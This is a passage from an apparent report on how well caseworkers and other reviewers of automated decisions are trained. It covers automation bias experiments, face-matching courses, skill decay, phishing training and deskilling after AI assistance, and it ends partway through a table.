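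### Hearing about failures and living through them

Most courses tell people that a system can fail, but a course can also let it fail during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two methods in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), using 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid alerted them when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair, but the students could also check the readings themselves.

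The students first spent a session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half the students, but for the other half it failed to report two of ten faults, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they noticed.

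The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time (an omission error), compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the figures were 22% and 18%, because most of the students who had only heard the warning had learned more from the first miss than from the warning.

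For the last fault, the aid gave a false diagnosis. 74% of the students followed it, and the two groups did about equally badly. Students who had seen the aid miss faults monitored the system more closely when there was no alarm, but they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly. That is discouraging for the benefits office, where the caseworker's main risk is following a wrong recommendation.

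Checking did matter. Students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had just looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so telling them to check more carefully would not have helped.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, which Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported in 2006, where the aid instead gave false diagnoses during training. Students who experienced these failures later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures were possible. However, they did not monitor the system any more closely when the aid was silent.

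Going by these experiments, training should include every important way a system can fail. For caseworkers, this would mean practice files with wrong recommendations to stop a benefit, and others where the system should have flagged something and didn't, as with the father whose child's birth never reached the database. The experiments were tiny, though, and the 2008 one tested each student on only one false diagnosis. They are better evidence that the type of failure matters than of how much the training would help in an office.

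Manzey later reviewed the wider research with Raja Parasuraman in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), where they concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The evidence supports them if they meant that training never removes the bias completely. Vicente and Matute's participants still did worse with a biased AI, despite a warning, than without the AI, and 18% of Bahner's students overlooked the next miss even after experiencing earlier ones.

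The sentence is wrong if it means that training makes no difference, and Manzey's own experiments are among the best evidence against it. A fall in omission errors from 80% to 18% would be very valuable in any workplace. The pessimistic reading has more support for commission errors, since 74% of the students followed the false diagnosis. But none of those students had practised on false diagnoses, so we can infer little from the result about what such practice could achieve.

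### Courses for people who compare faces

Face comparison offers a closer test of professional training. Passport offices, border agencies and police forces employ people to decide whether two photographs show the same person, often after face recognition software has suggested a match. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed the materials of eleven training courses and tested four of them. They point out that many organisations treat attendance as evidence of competence, and that the courses they tested were used to qualify staff to make critical identification decisions.

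In each evaluation, people matched faces before and after training, and a control group took the same tests around training that had nothing to do with faces or that earlier research had found ineffective. The results were as follows:

- Two one-hour online courses did not improve accuracy among 60 students, compared with 30 who took a health and safety course. The researchers assigned the students at random.
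- A half-day course did not improve accuracy among 204 staff of an Australian government agency. The comparison group was 42 people recruited online.
- A three-day course for a British police service produced a small improvement among 32 trainees on a standard face-matching test, compared with 20 students. It produced none on a test built from images like those in their casework, where the trainees scored 72% and the students 71%.

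It is hard to attribute the half-day course's failure to earlier training or poor teaching. About half the staff had received similar training before and might have had little to gain, but the course worked no better for the others. All eleven courses in the review included practical exercises with feedback, so the teaching was not bad in the usual sense.

After the half-day course, 93% of the trainees believed their accuracy had improved, compared with 31% of the control group, who had taken a course on resolving conflicts. An employer who judged the course by asking staff whether it had helped would have concluded that it was a great success. False confidence could make things worse if trainees become less likely to ask for a second opinion.

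The three-day course shows how the choice of test can make training look more effective than it is. Trainees scored 93% on the standard test, which uses clear photographs taken on the same day. The casework test included poor images, some taken years apart, and Towler and colleagues suggest that these may not have had enough detail for the feature-by-feature method the trainees had learned. This explanation is reasonable, but such images are a large part of the job. A certification based on the standard test would have given the police service very little information about how the trainees would do at work.

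These findings do not apply directly to the caseworker. Matching unfamiliar faces is a perceptual skill, and knowing more about the anatomy of ears apparently doesn't help much. A caseworker can learn the rule on back pay and apply it the same afternoon, so a course for caseworkers is more likely to teach something useful. But noticing that a file looks odd, and deciding whether to investigate it, may be more like comparing faces than knowing a rule.

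### Why are the specialists better?

Some people who compare faces professionally are much better at it than others. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian passport staff on a task much like reviewing an automated decision. For each passport photograph, face recognition software had searched a large database and returned the most similar faces. Participants had 18 seconds to decide which of eight candidates, if any, showed the same person.

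| Group | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff had received limited training and used the software in their daily work, yet they did no better than people who had never seen it. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had also found passport officers no more accurate than students. In the later study, the specialists, who examine suspected fraud in detail and receive more training, were about 20 points more accurate and much less likely to pick the wrong face when the right one was there. The three groups did not differ significantly in threshold, so the specialists' advantage came from telling faces apart better, not from greater caution.

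Half the lists in this test contained the person in the photograph. Matches are rare in real passport work, and White and colleagues expect that people would miss more of them there. The test still compares the groups fairly, but the specialists' score of 69.1% does not measure their accuracy on the job.

Towler and colleagues doubt that formal courses explain why the specialists, who trained for longer, did better, because the courses they tested achieved so little. One alternative explanation is selection. People differ widely in their ability to match faces, and the differences are stable from one test to another. Individual passport staff in the 2015 study scored from 20% to 85%. The passport office had no formal selection process for examiners at the time, but people who were good at the work may have sought it out or stayed in it because they believed they were good at it.

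The other main explanation is mentored practice. Examiners work alongside experienced colleagues, discuss difficult cases and get feedback on their decisions, whereas review staff make many fast decisions and rely mostly on the short courses. Experiments with ordinary participants make this plausible. Feedback improves accuracy in face matching, and poor performers do better in later tests after working in a pair with a good performer. Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough, since accuracy in the 2015 study was unrelated to years of employment.

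In earlier studies, examiners' ratings of individual features, such as ears and noses, were a better guide to identity than novices' ratings, and turning the photographs upside down hurt examiners' performance less. Towler and colleagues argue that natural ability and motivation do not account for these differences, which look more like the result of a learned method. The three-day course taught the beginnings of that method but produced neither sign of expertise.

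Selection and mentoring most likely both contribute, but comparing seven examiners with other people at a single point in time can't show how much each contributes. To find out, researchers would have to test recruits before they start, then follow those who receive mentoring and those who do not. If the advantage comes mostly from selection, a benefits agency should test applicants on sample files before hiring them as reviewers. If it comes mostly from mentoring, the agency should have experienced reviewers go through new reviewers' decisions with them for months, which would cost much more than a course.

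## How quickly does training fade when it is not refreshed?

Even reviewers who learned the job well can lose the skill if they rarely use it. People often forget much of what a course taught them within a year, and sometimes within a few months, but the speed varies too much between tasks for one refresher schedule to suit them all. Office staff who learned to spot phishing emails had lost about half their improvement after four months, though a short reminder may have restored some of it. But a much larger study at an American health system found that repeated phishing training did very little good, so a refresher is only worth having if the original training worked.

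A caseworker who reviews files every day can still lose the skill of spotting a particular error, such as the one about back pay, if it rarely comes up. This is separate from any skill she loses because the system now does the work for her.

### What makes a skill fade faster

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results, most of them from laboratory studies. Each result compares people's performance right after training with their performance after a period without practice. The difference, d, is measured in standard deviations. If d is −1, the average person after the gap does worse than about 84% of people fresh from training.

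| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The losses are large, but they don't grow steadily with time. Arthur and colleagues conclude that longer gaps bring more loss, based partly on a correlation of −0.51 across the eight rows. Without the three same-day results, that correlation is only about −0.07. Their abstract also gives the loss after a year as −1.4, but their results give it as −1.27.

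The pattern is probably uneven because the people retested after a week had mostly learned different tasks from those retested after a year. The table is good evidence that unused skills fade, but a benefits agency can't use it to estimate how much more a caseworker will have forgotten in June than in February.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a better guide to timing because it draws on 457 reports and treats time as continuous. After about 6.5 months without using a skill, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy. They lost half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. But the paper covers skills that involve physical movement, so these figures may not apply to reading a benefits file.

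Arthur and colleagues also found that accuracy declined more than speed (−1.00 against −0.32), and performance on mental tasks more than on physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75). Review is a mental task in which accuracy matters most, so it is probably among the skills that fade faster. A reviewer might still work quickly after her accuracy had slipped, and a manager who watched only her pace would not notice.

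The evidence is less clear on whether people retain fixed routines better. Arthur and colleagues found that tasks with a set sequence, such as a pre-flight check, held up better than open-ended ones, such as problem solving. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found the opposite. Arthur and colleagues suspect they got their result because more of the open-ended tasks were mental ones.

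Where people practise may also matter. Skills faded much more when people were tested in different conditions from those they trained in (−2.07 against −0.94), though only four results involved different conditions. This is a reason for caseworkers to practise in the software they will use instead of on printed examples.

Training people to a high standard does not guarantee that their skill will last. Earlier reviewers of this research considered *overlearning*, or practising beyond the point of first success, one of the best protections against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but few of their studies reported how much extra practice people had. In *Low Frequency, High Complexity*, clinicians practised a type of heart ultrasound on a simulator until they reached the full score of 32. After six months without use, their average score was 19. Monthly practice sessions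 brought it back up to 26.

### How long do resuscitation skills last?

Resuscitation is one of the best-studied examples, because many people take a course and then rarely or never treat a cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association's *Part 12*, on resuscitation education, says that skills often decay as early as three months after basic training.

*Effectiveness and sustainability of neonatal resuscitation training programs* reviews courses for health workers in low- and middle-income countries. Every study that tested people immediately after training found some improvement. Up to six months later, about 70% of the studies that measured skills still found them better than before the course. Beyond a year the share was about 55%, but only five studies followed people for that long. These are percentages of studies, so they don't show how much a typical health worker forgot.

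Some parts of a skill last longer than others. In *Skill retention after school-based CPR training*, Onbasilar, von Groote and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 studies of children who had learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In randomised trials, 78% of pupils called the emergency services in a test right after training, and 75% did so six to eight months later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a larger decline in the quality of chest compressions over the same period. This may be because remembering to call for help is more like remembering a rule, whereas compressing a chest to the right depth requires physical feel.

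A stable total score can hide the loss of a single skill. In *The efficacy of BLS training among fifth-year medical students*, total scores for basic life support stayed similar across three later tests, but students left out the surgical mask for the patient in about 30% of cases at the first two tests and in 65% at the third. Similarly, a reviewer's overall score could stay level while she forgot how to recognise one type of error.

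Skills don't always fade within a year. *Preservation of Basic Life Support Competencies Among Certified First Responders* followed 342 newly certified volunteers in Slovenia and found no statistically significant decline in skills or knowledge after their first year. How soon skills decline also varies widely between clinical tasks. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skills in emergency airway management and defibrillation decline four to six months after training and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months, while skill at inserting a dialysis catheter lasts for more than a year.

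Spreading practice out seems to help people retain what they learn. In *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, Lee (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that people generally retained more from spaced sessions than from a single one. Some trials suggest this holds even when the total training time is the same. Resuscitation Council UK's *Education Guidelines* also recommend spaced learning. An agency with one day to spend on training might therefore do better to split it into several short sessions over the year.

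### Spotting phishing emails

Phishing emails are disguised as messages from a trusted sender to get people to click a harmful link, open a harmful file or reveal a password. Spotting them is much like reviewing automated decisions, because most emails are genuine and the evidence against a bad one is often something a busy person doesn't look at, such as the real address behind a link.

*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) studied staff at a German state surveying office who had to attend a tutorial of three to four hours on three topics, one of which was phishing. Staff were tested on 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. A different group took the test at each point, so practice on it can't explain the results. The last column below shows how much of the initial gain in d′ (the ability to tell phishing emails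 from legitimate ones) was left.

| When staff took the test | Number of people | d′ | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | – |
| Right after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months later | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| 6 months later | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 8 months later | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |
| 12 months later | 36 | 1.55 | 43% |

The tutorial raised the share of phishing emails that staff caught from 62% to 80%. Their threshold for calling an email phishing did not change significantly at any point, so they had become better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones, not just more suspicious, and this ability then faded.

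Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the effect had worn off after six months, because staff no longer did significantly better than before the tutorial. But the lack of a significant difference does not show that the benefit had gone, especially in groups this small. About a third of the gain seems to have remained at six months. The group tested at 12 months scored higher than the group tested at six. That difference may well be chance, but it doesn't suggest that staff had returned to their original level.

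At six months, other groups received one of four reminders and took the test immediately afterwards. Those who got a text, a video or interactive examples scored between 1.6 and 1.8, significantly better than staff before the tutorial. The fourth reminder, a shortened text that took about three minutes, did not produce a significant improvement. Six months later, the video group scored 1.77 and the interactive group 1.96, both still significantly better than before the tutorial. Reinheimer and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the longer text still worked by then.

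The study compared staff who got reminders with staff who had not yet had the tutorial, which can overstate the reminders' effect. The right comparison is with trained staff who got no reminder, who scored 1.45 at six months and 1.55 at 12 months. The reminders may have improved on those scores, but the later results come from only 17 people who got the video and 12 who got the interactive examples. No group that got a reminder scored as well as staff who had just finished the tutorial.

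The test was also easier than real work, because half the emails were phishing attempts and staff knew to look for them. It measured whether staff could spot a phishing email, but not whether they would think to check for one during their normal work.

### Repeating a course that does not work

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month experiment at UC San Diego Health. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to employees' ordinary inboxes and recorded which of the 19,789 employees clicked the links.

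All of these employees had to take an online security course every year. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it over a year ago. Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for this comparison, so the result alone could mean either that the course had no effect or that its effect didn't fade. Given the German results, perfect retention for more than a year would be surprising, so the course more likely did little to begin with.

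The study also included a randomised experiment in which some employees who clicked saw a training page about phishing, while a control group saw only an error message. Training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but almost 31% clicked on one about holiday policy.

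Part of the explanation is that employees barely looked at the training. More than half the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and only 24% were completed. In the German study, by contrast, staff had to spend several minutes on a reminder before they could take the test.

Employees who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of later clicking on a bad link than those who had received one without finishing it. Those who completed several sessions of static text were more likely to click, with odds about 18% higher for each session. Neither result proves that the type of training made the difference. People who finish an interactive exercise may be more careful anyway, and only people who keep clicking on bad links are offered several sessions.

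Ho and colleagues counted clicks on bad emails but not how often people ignored genuine ones, so any drop in clicks could reflect greater suspicion rather than better judgement. But training had so little effect on clicks that there was not much benefit to lose or refresh. For a benefits agency, a yearly refresher makes sense if caseworkers caught more wrong recommendations after the original course. If they did not, the agency needs a different course rather than a refresher.

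### Training in judging AI output

There is much less evidence on how long people remember training in judging AI output. In the studies described earlier, the French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and the Estonian students took theirs straight after reading about ChatGPT.

Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, registered a trial with a longer gap, involving 480 vocational students in 24 classes in Chongqing, China. Some classes learned a five-step procedure for making decisions, with prompts that the teachers gradually withdrew over four weekly sessions. Half of these classes, and half of the others, also had access to an AI model. Later, without the prompts, the students who had trained with AI judged 10 pieces of AI advice, some correct and some with faults such as factual errors or missing constraints. To succeed on an item, a student had to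 treat the advice appropriately, reach a sound judgement and explain it adequately.

This is close to what a reviewer has to do, and a test without the prompts is the right way to check whether students had learned the procedure. But the registry entry contains no results. Xiong registered the trial only after it had finished, so there was no public record of the planned outcomes beforehand. The last test came at most 39 days after training ended.

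None of these three studies followed working reviewers or lasted even two months after training, so they can't show whether a caseworker who did well in January will still do well in November.

### A simple model of decay

Until someone measures this directly, a formula can at least show what an employer would need to know. It describes a skill that fades quickly at first and then levels off:

S(t) = F + (S0 − F)e^(−t/τ)

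- S(t) is the reviewer's skill after t months without practice, here her catch rate.
- S0 is her skill right after training.
- F is the floor, the level at which her skill eventually settles.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) sets the speed of fading, in months. After τ months, about 37% of her advantage over the floor is left.

Suppose a caseworker catches 80% of wrong recommendations after training, her floor is 50% and τ is 12 months. Her catch rate falls to 65%, halfway to her floor, after τ × ln 2 ≈ 12 × 0.69 ≈ 8.3 months. The next table keeps the same starting rate and floor but changes τ.

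| τ | Months until her catch rate is 65% | Catch rate after 6 months | Catch rate after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.1 | 54% | 51% |
| 6 months | 4.2 | 61% | 54% |
| 12 months | 8.3 | 68% | 61% |
| 24 months | 16.6 | 73% | 68% |

If the lowest acceptable catch rate were 65%, a yearly test would be frequent enough with a τ of 24 months. With a τ of three months, the caseworker would be below 65% for about 10 months before the test revealed it.

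How long she stays above 65% also depends on the floor. With τ at 12 months, she would stay above it for 16.6 months if the floor were 60%, but for only 4.3 months if the floor were 30%. An employer therefore has to estimate both τ and the floor, and a single retest isn't enough to do that.

The German phishing results show how hard this is even with four later tests. If we assume that staff eventually return to their pre-tutorial d′, the scores at four and six months both imply a τ of about 5.5 months, but the score at 12 months is much higher than that τ predicts. A floor of about 1.4 with a τ of about three months fits the four scores better overall. Most of the decline would then have come in the first few months, and staff would have kept a modest improvement. The groups were too small to show which fit is right.

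The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Arthur and colleagues wanted to test whether forgetting slows over time, but their data were too uneven. *Procedural skill retention and decay* reports its average loss as a constant amount per month, which would be a straight line. The formula also can't predict the sudden drop that might follow when an agency installs a new model with different errors.

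An employer would have to measure τ separately for each type of error, since a caseworker may remember the rule on back pay for years but lose her ability to spot an odd-looking file within months. d′ would be a better measure to track than the catch rate used in the example, because the catch rate also depends on her threshold for flagging an error.

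## Does doing the job keep reviewers competent?

The best argument for one-off training is that the job itself maintains and improves reviewers' skills. Skills fade when people don't use them, but a caseworker who reviews files every day gets constant practice. The course only has to get her started, and after five years she should be better than any course could have made her.

Doing the job keeps people competent when they find out that they were wrong. Reviewers of automated decisions rarely do, so they can repeat the same mistake for years. Experience seems to make some specialists somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. But a good system makes very few errors for reviewers to practise on, and an update can make what they have learned about its errors out of date.

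### Practice without feedback

Suppose the caseworker confirms a recommendation to stop someone's housing benefit. She usually can't tell afterwards whether the recommendation was right. She hears nothing more if it was right, or if it was wrong and the claimant doesn't appeal. A claimant who does appeal may win months later before a different official, and the caseworker may never hear about it.

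The caseworker may even learn to check less. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe a loop in which people check a reliable system less, suffer no bad consequences, and so check it even less. If she skips checking the payslip on a busy Monday and nothing goes wrong, skipping it on Tuesday seems reasonable.

Long service can add little to a reviewer's accuracy. In a 2014 study, White and colleagues had 30 passport officers in Sydney compare people standing at their desks with photographs on a laptop, about half of which showed someone else. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones. Officers in the study had done the job for an average of more than eight years, and some for over twenty, but length of service did not predict accuracy on this test or on two others.

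White and colleagues suggest that officers do not learn from experience because they rarely find out whether their decisions were right. They did not test this explanation, and face matching may be a hard skill to improve, since even training with feedback has brought only modest gains. Lack of practice was probably not the problem. White and colleagues report that the passport staff in the later study of face recognition software, who did no better than students, checked an average of 60 lists of possible matches a day.

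A caseworker has more to gain from feedback, because many of her mistakes involve rules she could learn. An employer could plant known errors among her real files and tell her afterwards which ones she missed.

### Physicians over a career

Physicians see some of their patients again, so they get more feedback than passport officers do. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations of how physicians' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 32, older or longer-serving physicians did worse on every outcome, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Only one found that they did better on every outcome.

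Younger or more recently trained physicians did better in all 12 evaluations of knowledge. In one of the stronger studies of patient outcomes, of 39,007 people treated for heart attacks, mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the treating physician had graduated.

*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* lists several things that change together over a career: memory may decline, time passes since training, standards change, and physicians specialise. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that practising medicine itself makes physicians worse at it. Some of Choudhry and colleagues' evidence points to changing standards. In one survey, physicians under 40 knew more than older physicians about which heart attack treatments save lives, and were less likely to believe in treatments that trials had since discredited. The older physicians may have remembered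 their training well, but some of it was out of date.

Later findings are more favourable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers 63 evaluations published after Choudhry and colleagues' search. In 43% of them, more experienced physicians did better on at least some measures, in 35% there was no association, and in 22% they did worse. The clearest benefit was in safety, particularly in surgery. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) also found that older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, though the differences in deaths from operations were inconsistent and often not significant. Outside surgery, the limited evidence favoured younger physicians.

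Feedback could explain why surgery is different. A surgeon often learns within days that an operation has gone wrong, whereas a physician who fails to prescribe aspirin to a patient with angina may never learn that the omission did harm. None of these reviews tested that explanation, but their results are mixed enough that an employer shouldn't accept years of service as proof of competence.

### Experience and wrong advice from an AI

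There is better evidence from radiology for the value of experience, because researchers have tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

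| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. When the suggestion was right, the groups scored almost the same, so a hospital that mostly saw correct suggestions would have had little chance of noticing which radiologists could recognize a wrong one.

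The size of the effect could be quite different in clinical practice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, real systems make far fewer errors than this simulated one, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. Frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual, while the lack of consequences might have made them less careful.

Experience gave stronger protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people reading brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 63.3% of readings without the AI's help but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without the AI. Each group made only 30 of these readings with the AI and 30 without, too few to show that experts are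 immune.

Both studies suggest that experience helps. But radiologists spend years training under supervision, and they can often find out what a biopsy or a later scan showed. Five years of confirming recommendations in a benefits office may not protect a caseworker as well.

### After a long run of correct outputs

Reichenbach and colleagues tested whether reviewers become more careless with every correct output. They had 88 engineering students use a version of the spacecraft simulation from Bahner's experiments. The students learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test to take part. They then worked with an automated aid, having been warned that it could be wrong and that they should always check it.

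The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one. Half the students had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students in each group followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 20.4% |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 4.5% |

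The longer run made no significant difference, but seeing one failure did. Students' trust in the aid recovered about 20 correct diagnoses after an early failure, but they kept checking it thoroughly. They looked at 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure.

This fills a gap left by Bahner's 2008 experiment, in which no student had practised on false diagnoses, and strengthens the case for including wrong recommendations in onboarding.

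The result is less reassuring about the long term. A caseworker may review twenty outputs in a morning, and the experiment lasted about two hours at most. The alarm also stayed red when the students approved the wrong repair, and a caseworker gets no such feedback. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and became less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the two results are hard to compare.

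Reichenbach and colleagues also asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly recall what the readings showed. An agency that logs whether caseworkers open the payslip would therefore miss those who open it without taking it in.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

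People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Training does not remove the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 new airport screeners in the United States in the final evaluation after their course. The screeners were worse at finding threats in simulated bags when at most 5% of the bags contained one than when half did. They had had little time to forget their training.

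The screeners got better at spotting rare threats after a short session with many threats and full feedback. They also became more willing to call a bag suspicious, which suggests that they had missed threats partly because they were too reluctant to flag bags.

Raising the threshold can be a sensible response to a reliable system. If almost every recommendation is right, a slightly odd file is probably fine. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that does the least total harm:

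c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′

p is the share of outputs that are wrong, and k is how many times worse it is to let a wrong output through than to reject a correct one. The table shows the formula's results for a reviewer whose discriminability (d′) is 2.12, the same as the caseworker's just after her course, if a wrongful stop does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best threshold (c) | Catch rate | Wrong outputs per 10,000 | Wrong outputs let through | Correct outputs rejected |
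|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 | 78% | 500 | 112 | 822 |
| 1% | 1.08 | 49% | 100 | 51 | 160 |
| 0.5% | 1.41 | 36% | 50 | 32 | 67 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but her catch rate falls by more than half as the system improves. The better system is still preferable, since far fewer people wrongly lose a benefit in the last row than in the first. But the agency can't rely on the catch rate it measured when errors were common. A test in which half the files are wrong would probably show a much higher catch rate than she achieves at work.

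Real reviewers don't calculate thresholds, and most have no way of knowing p or k. A caseworker who never hears about her mistakes will probably underestimate how often errors occur, and so may set her threshold higher than the formula would.

The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. Developers tend to fix obvious mistakes first, which could leave mostly cases where the evidence misleads people too. The reviewer's d′ would then fall as well, even though she had forgotten nothing.

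A good system can also change where people look. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but these are the omission errors that human reviewers should prevent.

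### Losing the ability to work unaided

Deskilling matters even for someone who only reviews, because checking a recommendation properly may mean working out the claimant's entitlement from scratch.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

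A fall of six percentage points could matter a great deal to patients, but the AI may not have caused it. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign doctors at random to use AI, and they compared two short periods that may have differed in season, patients or other conditions. Making the AI available may also have changed which patients were examined without it. Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have paid less attention without losing any skill.

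Experiments can establish cause, but so far they have covered only very short periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to solve fraction problems with or without a chatbot, then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it got 57% right, compared with 73% among those who had worked alone. Because more weak participants may have stayed in the chatbot group than in the other group, Liu and colleagues ran another experiment that tested participants beforehand. The gap narrowed, with scores of 71% and 77%, but remained statistically significant.

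These people had used the chatbot for only about ten minutes, so they can hardly have forgotten how to do fractions. They may instead have been less willing to try, since their pay didn't depend on the results, and in the first experiment those who had lost the chatbot skipped more problems. A reviewer who can work out an entitlement but no longer bothers to would also miss errors, and a course on the benefit rules wouldn't help her.

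*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items without it.

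In the last session, participants' accuracy on the new items was 15.3 percentage points lower than in the first. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study, but participants made both sets of judgements just after using the chatbot. On the items they judged at the start of each session, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains part of the larger fall. They had no group that worked without AI throughout, so they can't rule out boredom or harder items either.

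In the study, the chatbot gave participants the right answer to every item they discussed, yet they did not get better at judging items alone. Twelve discussions may be too few to learn from, but feedback on the right answer is probably not enough to improve people's judgment if someone else has done the reasoning.

How much of the task the system takes over may also matter. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three automated aids in the spacecraft simulation. People had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. A caseworker who only clicks "confirm" does a similar job.

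### When the system changes

Even a reviewer who has learned a system's weaknesses can do worse when the system improves. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a game in which people decided whether to accept an AI's recommendations about products from a simulated factory. The players gradually learned which products the AI got wrong. When the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one that made mistakes on different products, the players' results could get worse because they trusted the new AI on products it got wrong.

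The same could happen in the benefits office. Suppose the old version of the system gets 100 of every 1,000 recommendations wrong, and 80 of these errors involve back pay. The caseworker knows this weakness and catches 90% of the back-pay errors, but only 20% of the others. The new version makes 60 errors per 1,000. Ten involve back pay, and the other 50 involve claimants with two employers, whose cases the old version handled correctly.

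| | Errors by the system | Back pay errors she misses | Other errors she misses | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
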